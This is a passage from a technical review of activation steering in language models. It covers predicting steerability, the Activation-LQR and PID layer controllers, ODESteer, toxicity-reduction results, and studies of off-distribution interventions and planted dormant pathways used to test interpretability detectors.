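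They also simulated activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. $S$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. The simulation contained no later layers, so a poor vector can result from the training activations alone, even if later layers are not unusually sensitive. *TopoSteer* (2026) similarly uses the spread of the activation differences to choose layers without steering trials.

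Steering can still fail when the activations are well separated. Billa trained classifiers that distinguished the chosen answer from others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, but steering at early layers had no effect. A classifier can find a direction that separates the activations but has little effect on later layers. Consistent training activations make $v$ a better estimate of the behaviour's direction, but the output's response to $v$ depends on the downstream Jacobian.

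The evidence that consistency and separation predict which behaviours are steerable is currently stronger than the evidence that sensitivity does. It covers more models and behaviours, and the correlations hold within a single layer or after a strict adjustment for depth. Both kinds of evidence are correlational, because none of these researchers changed the consistency of the activations while keeping everything else fixed.

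### Following the perturbation after steering begins

A third approach starts the intervention, then predicts its outcome from the first few words of the response. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts. It labelled each response as steered too weakly, steered successfully, or steered so strongly that the model no longer answered the prompt coherently.

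For each response, they ran the steered model for a few tokens and then ran the unsteered model on the same text. They recorded the length of the perturbation and its angle to the steering vector at several later layers, along with other measurements, and trained a classifier to predict the label.

For vectors built from average differences, the classifier had an F1 score of about 0.72 (1 is perfect), averaged over the three labels, on concepts it had not seen. It recognised excessive steering best, and its most common error was labelling successful steering as too weak. Measurements from many layers contributed to its predictions, so the outcome did not depend on the perturbation at one critical depth.

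Direction seemed to matter more than length. The two most useful measurements were the steering vector's angle to the perturbation and its angle to the steered stream. The second angle also depends on steering strength, because adding more of a vector turns the stream towards it, so the result doesn't cleanly separate direction from length. It is still a reason to measure how a perturbation rotates as well as how much it grows.

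The classifier is already useful for choosing a strength. By first trying the strengths it rated most promising, Fan and colleagues found a successful one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

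## Planning an intervention across all layers

Most steering experiments add one vector at one layer, and experimenters choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Since the effects of small edits at different layers add up, one can instead use the layer Jacobians to calculate which combination of edits reaches a target with the least total change. Control engineers have long solved this kind of problem with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) applies LQR to language models.

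### A two-layer example

Suppose that the activation is a single number. An experimenter can add $u_1$ to it after the first layer and $u_2$ after the second, and the second layer triples any perturbation it receives. The aim is to shift the final value by 1:

$$3u_1+u_2=1.$$

Let the size of a plan be $u_1^2+u_2^2$. A late edit alone requires $u_2=1$, which gives a size of 1. An early edit alone requires $u_1=1/3$, which gives a size of about 0.11. The smallest plan that works combines $u_1=0.3$ and $u_2=0.1$, for a size of 0.1.

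We can find this plan by working backwards. After an early edit $u_1$, the late edit has to supply the remaining $1-3u_1$, and its squared size is $(1-3u_1)^2$. The early edit should therefore minimise $u_1^2+(1-3u_1)^2$, which gives $u_1=0.3$. If the second layer halved perturbations instead of tripling them, the same calculation would give 0.4 for the early edit and 0.8 for the late one.

The plan's accuracy depends on the estimate of the gain. If the second layer actually doubles perturbations, the fixed plan ends at 0.7. But an experimenter who measures the activation before making the late edit finds 0.6 and adds 0.4 to reach the target, and the squares of the two edits sum to 0.25. This feedback makes a rough model of the layers much more useful.

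### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues call their method Activation-LQR. It follows the same logic, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers.

The researchers first linearise each layer. They average the activations over prompts with the desired property, such as harmless text, and compute the Jacobian $J_l$ of every layer at that average. They do this once, before any steering.

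Next they set a target for the feature's strength at each layer. They subtract the average activation on contrasting prompts from the average on the desired ones. Let $\mu_l$ be the length of this difference and $v_l$ the unit vector in its direction. The feature's strength in an activation $h_l$ is $v_l^\top h_l$, and the target is $\lambda\mu_l$, where the experimenter chooses one $\lambda$ for all layers.

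The third step is to put a price on errors and on interventions. If $e_l$ is the deviation from the target activation and $u_l$ the vector added after layer $l$, LQR minimises

$$e_L^\top Q_L e_L+\sum_{l<L}\big(e_l^\top Q_l\,e_l+u_l^\top R_l\,u_l\big), \qquad e_{l+1}=J_l e_l+u_l.$$

Larger matrices $Q_l$ make errors more expensive, and larger matrices $R_l$ make interventions more expensive.

The fourth step solves this problem backwards from the last layer, starting with $S_L=Q_L$:

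$$K_l=(S_{l+1}+R_l)^{-1}S_{l+1}J_l, \qquad S_l=Q_l+J_l^\top S_{l+1}(J_l-K_l).$$

$e^\top S_l\,e$ is the lowest total penalty still achievable when the error at layer $l$ is $e$. The best correction for an error $e_l$ is $u_l=-K_le_l$, where $K_l$ is the gain matrix.

Finally, during generation, the method measures the feature's actual strength at each layer and adds

$$u_l=\big(\lambda\mu_l-v_l^\top h_l\big)\,K_lv_l.$$

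The bracketed term is the shortfall, so the edit shrinks as the activation approaches the target. The direction $K_lv_l$ generally differs from $v_l$ because it accounts for how the layers will change the error. If layer $l$ would remove the error anyway, $K_lv_l$ would be zero and the method would add nothing.

The method is only approximately optimal. LQR finds the best way to return to a fixed path, whereas Activation-LQR measures its error from the nearest activation with the target strength, which varies with the prompt. The method also edits only the last token and plans only that token's path through the layers, ignoring the effect on later tokens that attend to it.

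The target strength also needs care, because the method measures it from zero. Suppose contrasting prompts average 5 along $v_l$ and desired prompts average 7. Then $\mu_l=2$, and $\lambda=1$ sets a target of 2, below both averages. Planning removes the search over layers, but the researchers still tune $\lambda$, $Q$ and $R$ by experiment.

### Whether one set of Jacobians fits many prompts

Computing new Jacobians for every token would be far too slow, so the method reuses the same gains on all prompts. This works well only if each layer responds to perturbations similarly across prompts.

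To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the output directions the two Jacobians stretch most, weighting directions more the more they are stretched. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

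These scores are well above those for random matrices, but they leave out something that planning depends on. They compare only output directions, so the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

would get a perfect score for their most stretched direction. Yet the first passes on a perturbation along the first axis and the second erases it. A comparison of input directions, or of the two Jacobians' responses to the steering vector itself, would be more relevant.

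*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) gives further evidence for reusable linear models. It reports that linear models much smaller than the network describe its local behaviour across layers, and do so better in larger language models.

### The bound on tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the steered activation can stray from a reference path. Let $\hat J_l=J_l-K_l$ be the Jacobian with the correction included, and $\hat P_{m,l}$ the product of these matrices from layer $l$ to layer $m$. Then

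$$\|e_m\|\le\|\hat P_{m,1}\|\,\|e_1\|+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|\hat P_{m,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\|+\tfrac12M_i\|e_i\|^2\Big).$$

The first term is the remaining initial error. The sum contains the new errors from each layer, carried forward by the corrected propagator. $M_i$ bounds the curvature of layer $i$, as in the earlier formula for where linearisation fails. The vector $\varepsilon_i$ arises because the reference path is an average that no single prompt follows. For example, if a layer squares its input, the inputs $-1$ and $1$ average to $0$, which the layer maps to $0$, but their outputs average to $1$.

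The controller keeps the bound small if the corrected layers shrink errors quickly enough. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.1. If the corrected layers halve existing errors, the total never exceeds 0.2. If they amplify them by 10%, the total reaches about 8.8 after 24 layers.

The proof assumes that every layer is twice continuously differentiable and that the curvature limit holds in a neighbourhood containing the errors. It covers a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, but the steering controller responds only to the component along $v_l$. A second version of the bound covers feature strength, but it requires a reference path that already has the target strength at every layer, which the average over desired prompts may not have.

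In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed below the bound at every layer. The estimate of each $M_i$ came from the largest value in sampled runs, so these runs check the bound on typical prompts but don't guarantee it for all prompts. When the prompt was in Japanese and the reference path came from computer code, the bound became looser, but the tracking remained stable.

### Feedback without Jacobians

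Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, also treat layers as time steps, but their method needs no Jacobians. It uses a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard tool in industrial machinery. Let $r_l$ be the average activation on desired prompts minus the average on the prompts to be steered. The controller adds

$$u_l=K_p\,r_l+K_i\sum_{j<l}r_j+K_d\,(r_l-r_{l-1}),$$

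where $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are now plain numbers. The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated past error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. With only the first term, this is ordinary steering with an average difference at every layer.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the first term alone leaves a permanent error. Suppose each layer passes on the existing error and adds 0.1. If the controller removes half of the existing error at every layer, the error settles at 0.2. Adding the second term with $K_i=0.1$ eliminates this error, but slowly. Starting from 1, the error falls below zero by the fourth layer, reaches $-0.16$ at the seventh and comes within 0.02 of zero only at the fourteenth. The third term can reduce the overshoot. The researchers saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

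The stability theorem requires $|1-K_p|$ times the largest stretch factor of the average Jacobian to be below 1 at every layer. If that factor is 10, $K_p$ has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work outside this range, though without a guarantee.

The controller uses feedback only while the researchers construct the steering vectors, and it computes that feedback from averages over training prompts. The vectors are fixed during generation, so the controller can't respond to an unusual prompt. Skifstad and colleagues therefore built another version, S-PID, which measures the shortfall in the actual activation at each layer. S-PID is the most informative comparison because it has the same targets as Activation-LQR but doesn't use Jacobians.

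### ODESteer's time is not depth

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, also describe steering with a differential equation, but time in their equation stands for the strength of the intervention. Adding $T\,v(h)$ to an activation $h$ is one Euler step of size $T$ for

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=v(h).$$

ODESteer takes many small steps, recalculating the direction after each one. It takes all of these steps at one layer before the model runs the next. They are easy to mistake for steps from layer to layer, because *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the group that developed ODESteer, uses "time" to mean depth.

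Small steps help when the best direction depends on the activation. Suppose the direction is $v(h)=1-h$, which points towards 1 from either side. Starting from 0 with strength 2, a single step overshoots to 2, while many small steps end at 0.86. For a fixed steering vector, many small steps and a single large one give the same result.

ODESteer moves an activation in the direction that most quickly raises an estimate of how much more likely the activation is among desired examples than among undesired ones. In theory, an activation that enters the desirable region stays there as the steering strength increases, but the next layer can still move it out. ODESteer's results therefore don't show whether the network's own layers follow a flow.

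### Toxicity and its costs

Skifstad and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to produce offensive text. They repeated the test five times and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under another language model, Mistral 7B, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mean-AcT, one of the baselines, calculates average differences layer by layer, taking into account the edits at earlier layers. PID-AcT adds the PID terms of Nguyen and colleagues to Mean-AcT.

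| Method | Toxic, Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic, Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% | 5.14% | 6.74 | 66.0% |
| Activation addition | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% | 0.56% | 12.56 | 47.8% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% | 0.72% | 7.92 | 66.1% |
| PID-AcT | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% | 0.70% | 7.59 | 66.8% |
| ODESteer | 0.58% | 11.62 | 52.5% | 0.70% | 8.72 | 58.6% |
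| S-PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 53.2% | 0.66% | 8.10 | 65.8% |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% | 0.12% | 8.35 | 67.1% |

Two further baselines left between 0.64% and 1.04% of continuations toxic. Activation-LQR clearly reduced toxicity the most on these two models, to one or two continuations in 1,000. It also transferred well to a separate collection of internet comments, where vectors built from RealToxicityPrompts cut Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24%.

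MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original, but perplexity rose by 37% on Gemma-2-2B and 24% on Llama-3-8B. The paper calls these increases minimal, which seems too generous, especially since Mean-AcT reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.50% without raising perplexity. On Qwen-2.5-3B, Activation-LQR raised perplexity from 8.96 to 22.35, and the researchers could not explain why.

General-knowledge scores fell further with steering for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Activation-LQR raised Qwen-2.5-14B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53.2% to 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for ODESteer. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. The steering vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which covers the same questions as the open-ended version used in the test, so the improvement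 is weaker evidence of generalisation than the toxicity results.

The comparison with S-PID is more mixed than the table suggests. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the researchers varied $\lambda$ and measured the share of distinct word pairs in the output, which falls when a model repeats itself. On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR reached 1.3% toxicity with 55% distinct pairs, better on both counts than S-PID's 2.7% and 54%. S-PID did better on Gemma-2-2B, reaching 0.4% toxicity with 58% distinct pairs, while Activation-LQR's lowest toxicity was 1.0%, with 56%. At low values of $\lambda$, S-PID generally removed more toxicity, but it broke down sooner as $\lambda$ increased, often producing incoherent text at $\lambda=2$. Jacobians therefore seem most useful for strong steering, where poorly chosen additions to the activations do the most damage.

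The evidence that PID terms improve on Mean-AcT is also mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, adding these terms reduced Gemma-2-2B's toxicity from 0.68% to 0.51%, and Llama-3-8B's from 1.21% to 0.72%. In the table above, adding them increased Gemma's toxicity and left Llama's nearly unchanged.

Activation-LQR needs a gain matrix for every layer. These matrices add about 2 GB to the 9.6 GB that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes up in the researchers' setup. The method also slowed generation on Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

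### A transformer trained to be steered

Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, built continuous depth into the model instead of looking for it in an existing one. In a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, a neural ODE replaced the two middle layers:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau}=\alpha\,F(H,\tau,u).$$

Here $H$ is the state of all tokens, $\tau$ is depth within the block, $\alpha$ is a learned scale, and $u$ is a control signal that the user sets. The block was trained to complete "The movie was" with "good" when $u=1$ and "bad" when $u=-1$. After training, the model gave "good" a probability of 98% with $u=1$ and "bad" a probability of 88% with $u=-1$. It already gave "good" 91% with $u=0$, so the result for $u=-1$ is more impressive. These figures are word probabilities for a single prompt, although Jemley calls them accuracies.

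Jemley also replaced the four Euler steps used in training with a more accurate solver, and the path changed by only 0.068%. The model therefore passes a test that some of the neural ODEs of Ott and colleagues failed, but the small learned scale makes the test easy here. Training reduced $\alpha$ to 0.065 in the first experiment, and for the simple equation $dH/d\tau=0.065H$, four Euler steps differ from the exact solution by about 0.05%.

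The experiment shows that a small model can learn to use a control signal that acts throughout a continuous block. It doesn't show how ordinary transformers respond to steering, because this model was trained with the signal and applies the same function throughout the block.

### Local linearity without depth smoothness

Activation-LQR relies on each layer responding similarly across prompts, but neighbouring layers can respond differently from each other. The backward calculation uses a separate Jacobian for each layer, so it works just as well when consecutive Jacobians have nothing in common. The similarity test compares different prompts at the same layer, whereas Aubry and colleagues measured coupling between layers. The method's success is therefore evidence of useful local linearity, but not of depth smoothness.

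Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) extended planning across layers to video models in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*. The models they steered turn noise into a video by running the same stack of layers several times, and a separate formula updates the video after each run. They treated all the layers and updates as one long sequence of steps, although an update has little in common with a transformer layer. The planned interventions still reduced the average share of videos with unsafe content from 36.9% to 14.6% on one benchmark.

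A full Jacobian for such a model would take up more than 30 petabytes, so Hong and colleagues planned in a space with far fewer dimensions, derived from pairs of prompts with and without the unwanted content. As in language models, Jacobians from different prompts were much more alike than random matrices. The researchers warn that the linear model may be less accurate on prompts chosen to defeat it. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same regulator for models that generate actions.

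Even the evidence for local linearity is partly indirect, because feedback can compensate for a poor model of the layers. A direct test would replace every Jacobian in Activation-LQR with the identity and retune the settings. If the penalties are equal in all directions, each gain matrix reduces to a single number, and the controller just adds a multiple of $v_l$. If the real Jacobians still performed better, their advantage would have to come from their predictions about later layers.

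A similar test of depth smoothness would replace each layer's Jacobian with the next layer's when calculating the gains. If steering worked as well as with the original Jacobians, and clearly better than with the identity, neighbouring layers would have to respond to these perturbations in much the same way.

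## Interventions that push activations off-distribution

Layer Jacobians computed at activations from ordinary prompts may poorly predict the effects of an edit that moves the residual stream to a state no ordinary prompt would produce. Even a successful edit of this kind may provide little evidence about how the model normally works.

The difference between natural and off-distribution activations is a matter of degree. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window can accept only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost never lands exactly on one. The theorem applies equally to tiny and huge shifts, so a test that separates harmless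 edits from harmful ones has to measure distance. In three small models, Mishra and colleagues found that steered activations were far from the natural activations of every token, but the nearest natural activations usually still belonged to the original prompt.

### Three ways to be unusual

An activation can be off-distribution because it is too long, because it points in a direction that natural activations rarely use, or because it combines ordinary features in an unusual way. The Mahalanobis distance covers all three by rescaling each direction according to how much natural activations vary along it:

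$$D=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average natural activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Suppose that natural activations have three coordinates, all averaging zero. The first two have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The third has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and varies independently.

| Edited activation | What is unusual | Length | Mahalanobis distance |
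|---|---|---|---|
| $(6,\,6,\,0)$ | Length | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| $(0,\,0,\,0.6)$ | Direction | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| $(1,\,-1,\,0)$ | Combination | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The distances are almost equal, but the problems need different solutions. A weaker edit would fix the excessive length, and removing the third coordinate would fix the unusual direction. Checking each coordinate separately would miss the unusual combination, because 1 and −1 are both ordinary values. Patching can also create unusual combinations across tokens. A vector copied from another prompt is natural by itself, but the model may never produce it alongside the current prompt's other vectors.

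A threshold on Mahalanobis distance needs to account for the number of dimensions $d$, because a typical natural activation has a distance of about $\sqrt d$. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, by default flags patched activations with a distance above 2. In 100 dimensions, a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 10, so this threshold would flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance.

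An edited activation can have a high cosine similarity with the original and still be off-distribution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals, and concludes that they stayed within the natural range. But 90% of pairs of natural activations had cosines between 0.997 and 1.000, so an edit with a cosine of 0.991 would fall outside that range. When all activations share a large component, subtracting their average before computing cosines makes the test more sensitive.

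The Mahalanobis distance also fails when natural activations lie on a curved set. If they form a circle, the centre has a distance of zero even though no natural activation is there. Researchers also measure the distance to the nearest natural activation, or to a flat patch fitted to several nearby ones (the local PCA distance). To compare whole collections of activations, they use the earth mover's distance, the average distance the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones.

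### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three common intervention methods on Llama-based models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between two average activations. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to swap between two runs so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. All three produced activations that were farther from natural ones, measured by earth mover's distance, than two natural samples were from each other.

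Simple patching can also push activations off-distribution. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that patching coordinates can move activations outside any convex set except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

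Divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, for example because it lies in directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. A change that cancels out before the output could still invalidate a claim about a layer in between, though not a claim about the output.

Divergence is harmful if it activates a dormant pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to two class-B activations moves both into class A, so both interventions look successful if only the outputs are checked. However, one changes class through unit 1, as a natural input might, while the other does so only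 through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

When Grant and colleagues moved the second activation back to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations, the network no longer classified it as class A. They take this as confirmation that the dormant pathway caused the success. However, that point is exactly the average of the two natural activations. Averaging natural activations can evidently produce a point that the network doesn't treat as natural, so this is not a clean control.

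A dormant pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a separate context signal can push the network towards a third class, C. After the intervention, the network switches to C when this signal exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural inputs it switches only above 1.25. Tests that keep the signal below 0.75 would miss the problem.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains DAS. For each edited activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations with the feature values that the edit is meant to produce. The added term, with this average written as $h^*$, is

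$$\tfrac12\|\hat h-h^*\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h^*).$$

With a small weight on this term, edited activations in the 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to natural ones without loss of accuracy. In a small synthetic task, training with a version of this term alone cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007. Across 30 training runs, runs with less divergence also transferred better to unseen classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used different losses, which may explain some of this relationship.

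The method reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to remove dormant pathways. Its target is also an average, and the three-unit example shows that an average can be a bad target.

### Test cases with a known mechanism

Grant and colleagues left open how to tell harmful from harmless divergence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built test cases for this by planting dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king.

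Each test model had 24 added units, each of which read one direction in a later layer and output zero unless the signal along that direction exceeded its highest value on any test prompt. The units therefore didn't change the model's choices on those prompts when there was no intervention, but an intervention could push the signal past the threshold and change the answer. To find the mechanism behind each intervention's effect, Liu and Chen measured the effect with the added units on and off. An intervention that succeeded with the units on but failed with them off had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

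Some pathways used new neurons, and others drove either one or 64 existing neurons outside their natural ranges. The pathways that were hardest to detect spread their effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

The simplest detectors measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Grant and colleagues propose taking the part of the edited activation that lies outside the local flat patch of natural activations, adding it to other natural activations, and checking whether the answer changes. Liu and Chen's detector reruns the model with each MLP neuron in later layers held within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's MLP activations onto a flat patch fitted to natural ones.

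The table shows the detectors' AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Single neurons out of range | Only the combination unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
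| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Method of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Limiting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Limiting after moving to natural patch | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The local distances were often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because many wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance was more informative when they included failed interventions and used it to identify those that depended mainly on planted pathways, with nearest-neighbour scores between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance therefore gives some information about whether an edit disturbs the network, but it is a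 poor test of whether a success is genuine.

Limiting later neurons scores highly partly because most of the planted pathways work by pushing neurons out of range. The unusual combinations are a fairer test, and results on them vary widely. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector did clearly better than guessing.

### Optimisation finds the shortcut

Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially likely to find a dormant pathway. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task in models with the more visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers, which lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89% but cut the share of successes that depended on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the answer,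 nearly all remaining successes on the pronoun task used planted pathways even with the penalty.

Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred it from its usual direction and the direction of greatest variation, where 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious. These are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and self-repair can distort the measurement. The low rates elsewhere suggest that few successes depend heavily on out-of-range neurons. They don't rule out reliance on unusual combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of planted pathways of that kind.

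### Growth along and across the natural set

The theory of perturbations can describe what happens after an edit leaves the natural activations. Suppose that the natural states at each layer, with all tokens taken together, lie close to a smooth surface. We can split a small perturbation into a part along the surface, $\delta^\parallel$, and a part across it, $\delta^\perp$. Each layer maps natural states to natural states, so to first order a perturbation along one surface stays along the next:

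$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta^\parallel_{l+1}\\ \delta^\perp_{l+1}\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}B_l & C_l\\ 0 & D_l\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta^\parallel_l\\ \delta^\perp_l\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $D_{m-1}\cdots D_l$ determines how the distance from the surface changes between layers $l$ and $m$. The state returns towards natural activations if the product shrinks every vector, but perturbations in any directions it stretches move further away. Because the residual stream grows with depth, it makes sense to measure this distance relative to the spread of natural activations at each layer.

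This decomposition requires only differentiable layers and a smooth set of natural activations. Modeling the network as a flow would add only that a state moving back toward this set never reaches it exactly.

The matrix $C_l$ turns a perturbation off the surface into one along it, so a state can return to the natural set at the wrong point. The same one-way coupling produced temporary growth in the earlier two-variable example.

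To see this, let the natural states lie near the horizontal axis, and let the sign of $x$ determine the answer. The unedited run stays at $x=-1$, $y=0$, and the intervention changes only $y$. Here are three possible flows:

| Equations | Value of $y$ at start | Value of $y$ at $t=3$ | Value of $x$ at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot y=-y,\;\dot x=3y$ | 1 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| $\dot y=0,\;\dot x=10\max(y-0.1,\,0)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
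| $\dot y=y,\;\dot x=0$ | 0.2 | 4.0 | −1 |

With the first flow, the state returns almost completely to the axis, but the answer has changed. Measuring the distance from the axis near the end of the network would not reveal the problem. With the second, the state stays close to the axis throughout, but if natural values of $y$ never exceed 0.1, the answer changes through a mechanism that natural inputs never use. With the third, the state moves far from the axis, which is harmless as long as nothing later in the network depends on $y$. Stability across the natural set is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention to work by the model's usual mechanism.

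### What researchers have measured

No study covered here has directly measured growth across the natural set from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts tracked the partial return of displaced states, but only within a plane.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they perturbed activations at earlier layers and compared how strongly the final layer responds to perturbations along the natural set with how strongly it responds to perturbations across it. They estimated the directions along the set by following small changes in the token embeddings through the model.

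At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the directions along the set made up about 11% of the dimensions but accounted for 26% of the squared response. A random perturbation along the set therefore had about 1.7 times as large an effect as an equally long one across it. This was the largest difference at any layer tested, and at some layers there was almost none. This is evidence against the idea that later layers filter out anything unnatural, but errors in estimating the directions would also make the two responses look more alike.

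Mackey and colleagues measured the whole response at the final layer, regardless of direction, so their results don't show whether a state returns to the natural set. In the notation above, the response to a perturbation across the set combines the effects of $C_l$ and $D_l$.

Liu and Chen's results suggest that activations may partly return toward the natural distribution after an intervention. The suspicious interventions in Qwen2.5-7B started 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as ordinary patches did, but were only about twice as far in later layers. The initial distances are in the residual stream and the later ones are in MLP activations, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

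There are theoretical reasons to doubt that training controls how a network responds when an intervention pushes activations off the set of natural activations. Mackey and colleagues proved that two smooth functions can agree on every natural activation and still respond differently to perturbations that leave the set. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that training leaves this response essentially undefined and that the response reflects the random initial weights. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) derives much smaller weight updates for directions that leave the set than for directions along it.

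However, the same weight matrices process both parts of a perturbation, so training can indirectly shape the response across the set. Mackey and colleagues found that this response was far from random. In two of the three models, the across part of the average Jacobian was about as useful as the whole Jacobian for reading concepts from activations.

Researchers could measure the growth directly by adding small perturbations that push activations off the set of natural activations at one layer, then recording the distance from that set at each later layer. The local PCA distance would work if the perturbations were much larger than the errors of the fitted patches. Researchers would also need to record how far each state moved along the set, because a state that returned to the wrong point would otherwise look fully recovered.

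### Whether leaving the distribution makes steering incoherent

Strong steering often makes a model's text repetitive or nonsensical. A common explanation is that the activations have become unnatural, which Braun lists as one of several hypotheses.

The best evidence for it comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop. They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one day's average to another's, either along a curve fitted to the loop or in a straight line.

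Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and these followed the curve.

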